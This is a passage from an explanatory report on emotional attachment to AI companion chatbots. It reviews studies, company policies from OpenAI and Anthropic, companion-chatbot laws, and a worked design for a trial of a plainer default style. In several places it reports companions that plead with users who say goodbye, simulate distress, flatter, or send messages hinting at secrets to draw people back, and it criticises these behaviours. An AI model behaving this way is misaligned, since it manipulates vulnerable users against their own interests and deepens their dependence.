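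A developer could instead intervene only with users who show signs of trouble. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, a pattern in which dependence becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgement. At least one behaviour appeared in 72 of the histories, but only 12 showed visible harm. If a system sent a warning after a single sign, at least 60 of its 72 warnings would go to people with no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to signs that recur and occur together, with stronger measures as the pattern worsens.

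Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up, so automatic warnings look feasible. But the company would have to scan intimate conversations, which some users would find worse than a reminder. It is also unclear when to step in. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is studying court documents and simulated conversations to find the right moment. The team may eventually try alerting users or changing the chatbot's replies.

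Limiting the messages that the system starts is less intrusive, since users can still open the app at any time. Some people would miss a friendly check-in, so a developer could turn these messages off by default and let users turn them on. Limiting only the number of messages could fail, because one message that hints at a secret might bring back more people than several plain reminders. The farewell results suggest this, although they concern people who were already in a conversation.

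Character.AI went furthest, banning under-18s from open-ended chat after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and a lawsuit blaming the app's design. The ban removes the risk for teenagers who obey it, but it also takes comfort away from those who were using the app without harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, yet several users described it as "absolute hell". Their posts don't show how most teenagers reacted or whether they felt better a few months later. The ban can also fail if teenagers lie about their age or move to an app with fewer safeguards. A company planning a similar restriction could stop new sign-ups first and let existing users leave gradually, though nobody has compared the two approaches.

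### Reminders that the system is not human

Repeated reminders that a chatbot is an AI are meant to weaken the impression of talking to a person. They may help someone who has come to believe that the chatbot is conscious or that a human is typing. The evidence that they help anyone else is weak. In the US study of CompanionSim, people found a chatbot less likeable and trusted it less with tasks when it mentioned being an AI. But these people were again judging as bystanders, and Anthis and colleagues cite research in which standard disclaimers often had little effect in real use.

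Many attached users already know they are talking to an AI, so a reminder tells them nothing new. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a post by a married man who deleted his AI companion because it was taking over his thoughts. He wrote, "I know she was just lines of code," but said the emotions were real and he felt broken.

Reminders that they are talking to an AI could harm isolated people. Someone who confides in a chatbot because nobody else is available may hear a reminder as a rejection, or as proof that nobody is listening. They might then stop confiding in anyone. The effect of AI labels makes this plausible, but the labelling experiments are weak evidence of how repeated reminders affect lonely people.

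A trial could settle much of this by comparing regular users who get a notice at the start of each session, every half hour or only at sign-up. It should measure comfort, loneliness and contact with other people as well as attachment, and report results for isolated users separately. Until then, developers who have a choice would do better to state the facts clearly at the start and whenever someone seems confused, and to avoid interrupting people in distress.

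### Memory, notice and designed endings

Judging by the two memory trials, switching off a chatbot's memory probably wouldn't weaken a new bond much, and users would have to repeat themselves. Letting users see, correct and delete what a companion remembers is easier to justify, because it would spare them old advice and painful subjects whether or not it affected attachment.

An export option lets people leave a service without losing their history, but it can also prolong their distress. One Reddit user kept loading saved conversations into new systems, saw the companion "glitch, and die again" each time, and described being addicted to the cycle.

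Announcing a model's retirement in advance gives people time to save their work, say goodbye or find other support. It doesn't prevent distress, since people protested the retirement of GPT-4o despite having about two weeks' notice. A longer notice period might help people prepare, or it might just prolong the dread. No company has published a comparison of shorter and longer notice periods.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose planning from the start for how a relationship with an AI companion will end. They analysed about 800 posts from five Reddit forums on AI companions. Users who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to repair their companion, while those who saw it as final were more likely to reflect and move on. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. These patterns may partly reflect differences between users, since someone ready to move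 on will also find it easier to accept that a companion has gone.

The team turned its findings into four design principles, each illustrated with a mock-up:

- Closure: the companion is a small cloud, not a human figure, and users know from the start that its life will end.
- Restoration: it helps the user set goals for relationships with people and practise towards them.
- Practice: any role-play has clear limits and a label that marks it as fiction.
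- Relatedness: at the end, the user takes away social skills that outlast the companion.

These are proposals for designers to discuss, and the team offers no evidence that they reduce attachment or grief. They suit a companion built for practising social skills better than one that people want to keep for years. A fixed lifespan could take comfort away from someone who still needs it, so it should at least be optional. The farewell needs as much care as the timing, because a companion that acts frightened or sad about its own ending could make users feel responsible for it, just as one that begs them not to log off might.

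## Deciding which changes are justified

Developers can use evidence to predict what a design change will probably do to users. Whether to make the change also depends on how much comfort is worth giving up to prevent some dependence, and on who should decide. Researchers, companies and users who are attached to the AI disagree about both.

### Keeping the bond and removing the pressure

De Freitas argues that society shouldn't try to prevent attachment to AI, because a secure attachment can do people good. He cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from taking their own lives. He would therefore keep a companion's availability, validation and empathy. He would remove simulated distress and whatever makes a companion unreliable, such as abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to a crisis. An auditor could ask whether a feature supports users or makes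 it harder for them to leave the app.

However, the features he would keep are, by his own account, the ones that make attachment to AI unusually strong. A companion that never pleads could still take up evenings that someone used to spend with friends. The 3% figure also relies on users' self-reports, and it can't show how many would have found help elsewhere. Still, the removals he lists are a sensible minimum because users would lose so little.

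### Asking users later

Kirk and colleagues are more concerned with how companies train models. Developers typically rely on people's ratings of short conversations, and the UK trial suggests that these ratings overestimate how much people will approve of a relationship-seeking model later. The appeal of relationship-seeking models faded, while ratings of helpfulness held steady. A company that waited a month before collecting ratings might therefore choose a more functional model.

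But the warm models were still slightly more engaging at the end of the month, so a user who wants warmth could fairly cite the trial. Training on month-long ratings might not reduce attachment much, because a company could end up with the moderately warm style that people liked best, which also produced the most attachment. Waiting for later ratings is worthwhile because it corrects a known error in them, but the company would still need to measure dependence separately.

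### One limit for every country

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues oppose uniform limits on human-like design because people respond to it differently across cultures. In their first study, people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. A limit based on American users could remove features that Brazilians value.

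The same figures could support stricter limits in the first group of countries, if seeing a chatbot as human makes people more likely to depend on it. But they are a poor basis for any national rules, because scores varied so much within each group. The standard deviation was about 1.2, nearly twice the 0.69-point gap between the groups, so two people in Lagos may differ more than the average Nigerian and the average German. This variation supports letting individuals choose a style more than giving each country its own. Some limits, such as those on how a chatbot responds to a goodbye, don't depend on how people feel about human-like design, because a user who says goodbye wants to leave, whatever country they live in.

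### Whether users have a right to their companions

*We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who first used AI for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She now has a romantic relationship with Theodore, a customised version of Claude. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she says. If an update to Claude made Theodore unrecognisable, she could reasonably feel that a company had ended her relationship without asking her. Many people who protested the loss of GPT-4o similarly appealed to users' rights.

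The claim is most convincing as a demand to be left alone. Adults form many unusual attachments, and a company that decides Vera's is unhealthy needs better evidence than its own distaste. The claim is less convincing as a demand that the company keep Theodore running. A chatbot exists only while someone pays for the servers, and a duty to preserve every version would stop developers from replacing a model that handles emergencies badly. The company could meet much of the demand without such a duty by giving users reasonable notice, a copy of their conversations and a period in which they can switch back.

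If a user became attached to a model because it flattered them, the attachment may not be fully their own choice. That is a good reason to remove the flattery, but a weaker reason to override what the user wants now, since plenty of human friendships also began with flattery.

### Whether companies should cultivate bonds at all

A stricter view is that commercial products shouldn't cultivate attachment at all. Companion apps typically make money from engagement, as De Freitas points out, so the company gains when a user finds it hard to leave. The user can't tell whether a kind message is meant to benefit them or the company. The company can also raise its prices, because the user can't get the same relationship from anyone else.

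Paying for care is not wrong in itself. People pay therapists and care workers, and often grow fond of them. But these workers have professional duties, and a good therapist wants clients to stop needing therapy. A subscription business loses money when its customers no longer need it. The objection is therefore mainly to this incentive, and a company could partly address it by not rewarding staff for increasing the hours people spend confiding in the product.

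Banning bonds altogether would be hard, because people form them with products that nobody designed for the purpose, as Vera did. According to *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay about ChatGPT, a model's behaviour also reflects both explicit design decisions and the way those decisions generalise, sometimes with unintended results. A company can be responsible for noticing and correcting behaviour it never intended.

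### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, as OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of these values bear on attachment. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "human agency" means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

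These values could conflict when a lonely user wants to talk all night. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI criticising both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI allows a model to raise something the user might regret, as long as the user makes the decision. On that reading, a model could suggest calling a friend, but it shouldn't secretly become colder for the user's own good.

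OpenAI addressed emotional reliance more directly a year earlier. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists it as one of three priorities for safety improvements, alongside psychosis and suicide. The company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and changed the Spec so that models would respect users' relationships with other people. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so this aim has probably survived the reorganisation. He also regrets that OpenAI removed wording about kindness and loving humanity, which it had treated as a matter of style.

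Under the 2025 Spec, the assistant was meant to help users "feel heard" in conversations about mental health, gently encourage them to seek other support, and never "change or quit the conversation" (OpenAI, 2025). Feeling heard is among the best-supported sources of comfort and closeness, so a model that follows this guidance well may also become harder to give up, a tension that any developer will face. The instruction not to quit would also rule out a strict session cap while someone is confiding in the model.

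In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also commits to optimising for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. For under-18s, its principles include encouraging offline relationships, and the product suggests breaks during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. Outsiders can't easily check the first commitment without seeing what the company measures and rewards.

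In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution permits Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while helping that person find support elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest, and its proposed test is whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because Claude adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

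The reflection test is more helpful for someone who wishes they used the chatbot less than for someone like Vera, who might wholeheartedly endorse her relationship even if it were crowding out other people. A model also has access only to the conversation, which may not show whether the user has seen a friend this month.

Policies like these indicate what companies intend, and tests of replies can show whether the models comply. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65–80%. But neither company's policy shows that users have become less dependent.

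### What the laws require

New York and California were early to pass laws specifically on companion chatbots. China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect in July 2026, but the table describes the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025.

| Measure | Requirements most relevant to attachment | Cause it touches |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Tell users that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours of continuous use | Human-like cues |
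| California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Human-like cues |
| | Remind known minors every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break | Human-like cues and, weakly, availability |
| China's draft rules | Remind users that they are talking to an AI, especially if they show signs of dependence | Human-like cues |
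| | Suggest a pause after two hours, and let users leave without obstruction | Availability |
| | Give notice before withdrawing a function | Availability and continuity |

Both American laws also require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. These protocols may save lives, but they don't target any of the three causes of attachment. None of the measures in the table limits task competence.

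The disclosure rules are meant to keep users from believing that a chatbot is human, but most users don't believe that. In the ten-country study, participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the chatbot had instructions not to pretend to be human. Almost 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. Disclosure is worth requiring because people are entitled to the truth, but it probably won't prevent attachment.

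Laws also differ in how they define companion systems. New York's law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation on personal matters. A company might avoid the law by switching off memory, although doing so had little effect on attachment in two randomised trials. California's definition depends more on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so it could cover a general-purpose assistant whose developer never meant to build a companion.

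China's draft went furthest. It would also have barred companies from designing products with the goal of replacing users' social lives or inducing addiction, and required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. Unlike a disclosure every three hours, a rule that users must be able to leave freely addresses the pleading farewells that De Freitas wants to remove.

### A worked decision

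Suppose a company runs a general-purpose assistant with 100,000 regular users. The assistant has started telling users that it missed them and enjoyed their last chat. The company is considering a new default style that drops these claims but still expresses sympathy.

The company should first name the harm. "Too much attachment" is too vague, because some attached users are doing well. The company decides to target emotional dependence.

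The UK trial gives a first idea of the scale. It found a number needed to harm of 23 for the pattern of falling liking and rising wanting, so for 100,000 users:

100,000 / 23 ≈ 4,300 extra people

This figure is far too high for the change under discussion. The trial compared warm models with unusually cold ones, which were on average 1.5 apart on the steering scale. Suppose that the assistant stands at 0.28, like the median model released in 2025, and that the new style would bring it down to zero. If the effect were spread evenly along the scale, the change would prevent

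4,300 × 0.28 / 1.5 ≈ 800 cases

Even the figure of 800 is only a rough estimate. Attachment didn't rise evenly in the trial, so the effect could be larger or smaller over this part of the scale. Dropping a few claims of feeling may also move the model less than the full distance from 0.28 to zero. About 21% of people with a cold model showed the pattern anyway, which would be 21,000 of the company's users. Most of them would be unaffected by any change of style, and the pattern is only a possible early sign of dependence.

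Next, the company has to choose which cause of attachment to reduce. Making the model less competent would hurt everyone who uses it for work. Closing the assistant at night would take it away from people when nobody else is awake, and no trial has shown that restricted hours reduce dependence. The assistant's claims to have feelings are the best candidate for removal because it can be just as useful without them, though no trial has tested removing them alone.

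The company then lists what users could lose. Most would lose very little. Some enjoy being told that the assistant missed them, and a few may feel that someone who liked them has become distant. They might also feel less understood, and so less comforted, even if the sympathetic wording stays. If the assistant also pleaded with users who said goodbye, the company could remove those replies without waiting for a trial.

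The test should last at least a month, and preferably two, because a one-week test could miss much of the effect. In the UK trial, emotional topics raised reliance by 7.2 points more than policy topics in the first week and by 10.1 points more in the fourth. Over the same period, the gap between the two topics in people's comfort with sharing personal information grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points.

The company randomly assigns 20,000 adult users to the old or new style, tells them that it is testing a change, and offers them a way to switch back. Those who switch still count in their original group. The main outcome is the average score on a dependence questionnaire, because detecting a drop of 0.8 percentage points in cases of the liking-and-wanting pattern would take roughly 86,000 people. With 20,000 people, the trial has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations in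 the average score.

After eight weeks, users who consent again go without the assistant for three days, while emergency information stays available. The company compares longing, comfort-seeking and contact with other people between the two styles. It also records who refuses, because the most attached users may be the least willing to take part. If one style led more people to refuse, leaving them out of the analysis would make that style look better than it was.

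Distress during those three days would not settle the matter, because someone can miss an assistant and still be better off without it for a while. In an experiment described in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), regular users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks felt less lonely and saw more people in person. Most of these users relied on AI mainly for everyday work, so the benefit may have had little to do with warmth. A plainer style could therefore leave an important effect of the company's product unchanged.

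To check on vulnerable groups, the company asks all participants at the start how much they want connection, how anxious they are about being abandoned, how close they already feel to the assistant and how often they see other people. If 2,000 of the participants are isolated, the trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 standard deviations or more among them. Finding no significant difference in this group would therefore be weak reassurance. Interviews with some of them would help. Teenagers need separate safeguards and shouldn't be in this trial.

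Finally, before anyone gets the new style, the company publishes the results that would make it reverse the change. The thresholds below are illustrative, and another company could reasonably choose different ones:

- If dependence has not measurably fallen after eight weeks, the old style returns, because users would be giving something up for no clear benefit.
- If average loneliness rises by more than 0.05 standard deviations, the old style returns even if dependence has fallen.
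- If isolated users get noticeably less comfort, by 0.15 standard deviations or more, they can have the old style back while the company looks for a gentler change.
- If many more people leave under the new style, the company asks where they have gone before it extends the change to anyone else. A user who has moved to a companion app that begs them to stay has not become safer.

Someone outside the team responsible for engagement should decide whether these conditions are met. A company that sets the thresholds after seeing the results could justify almost any style, including the one that keeps people talking longest.
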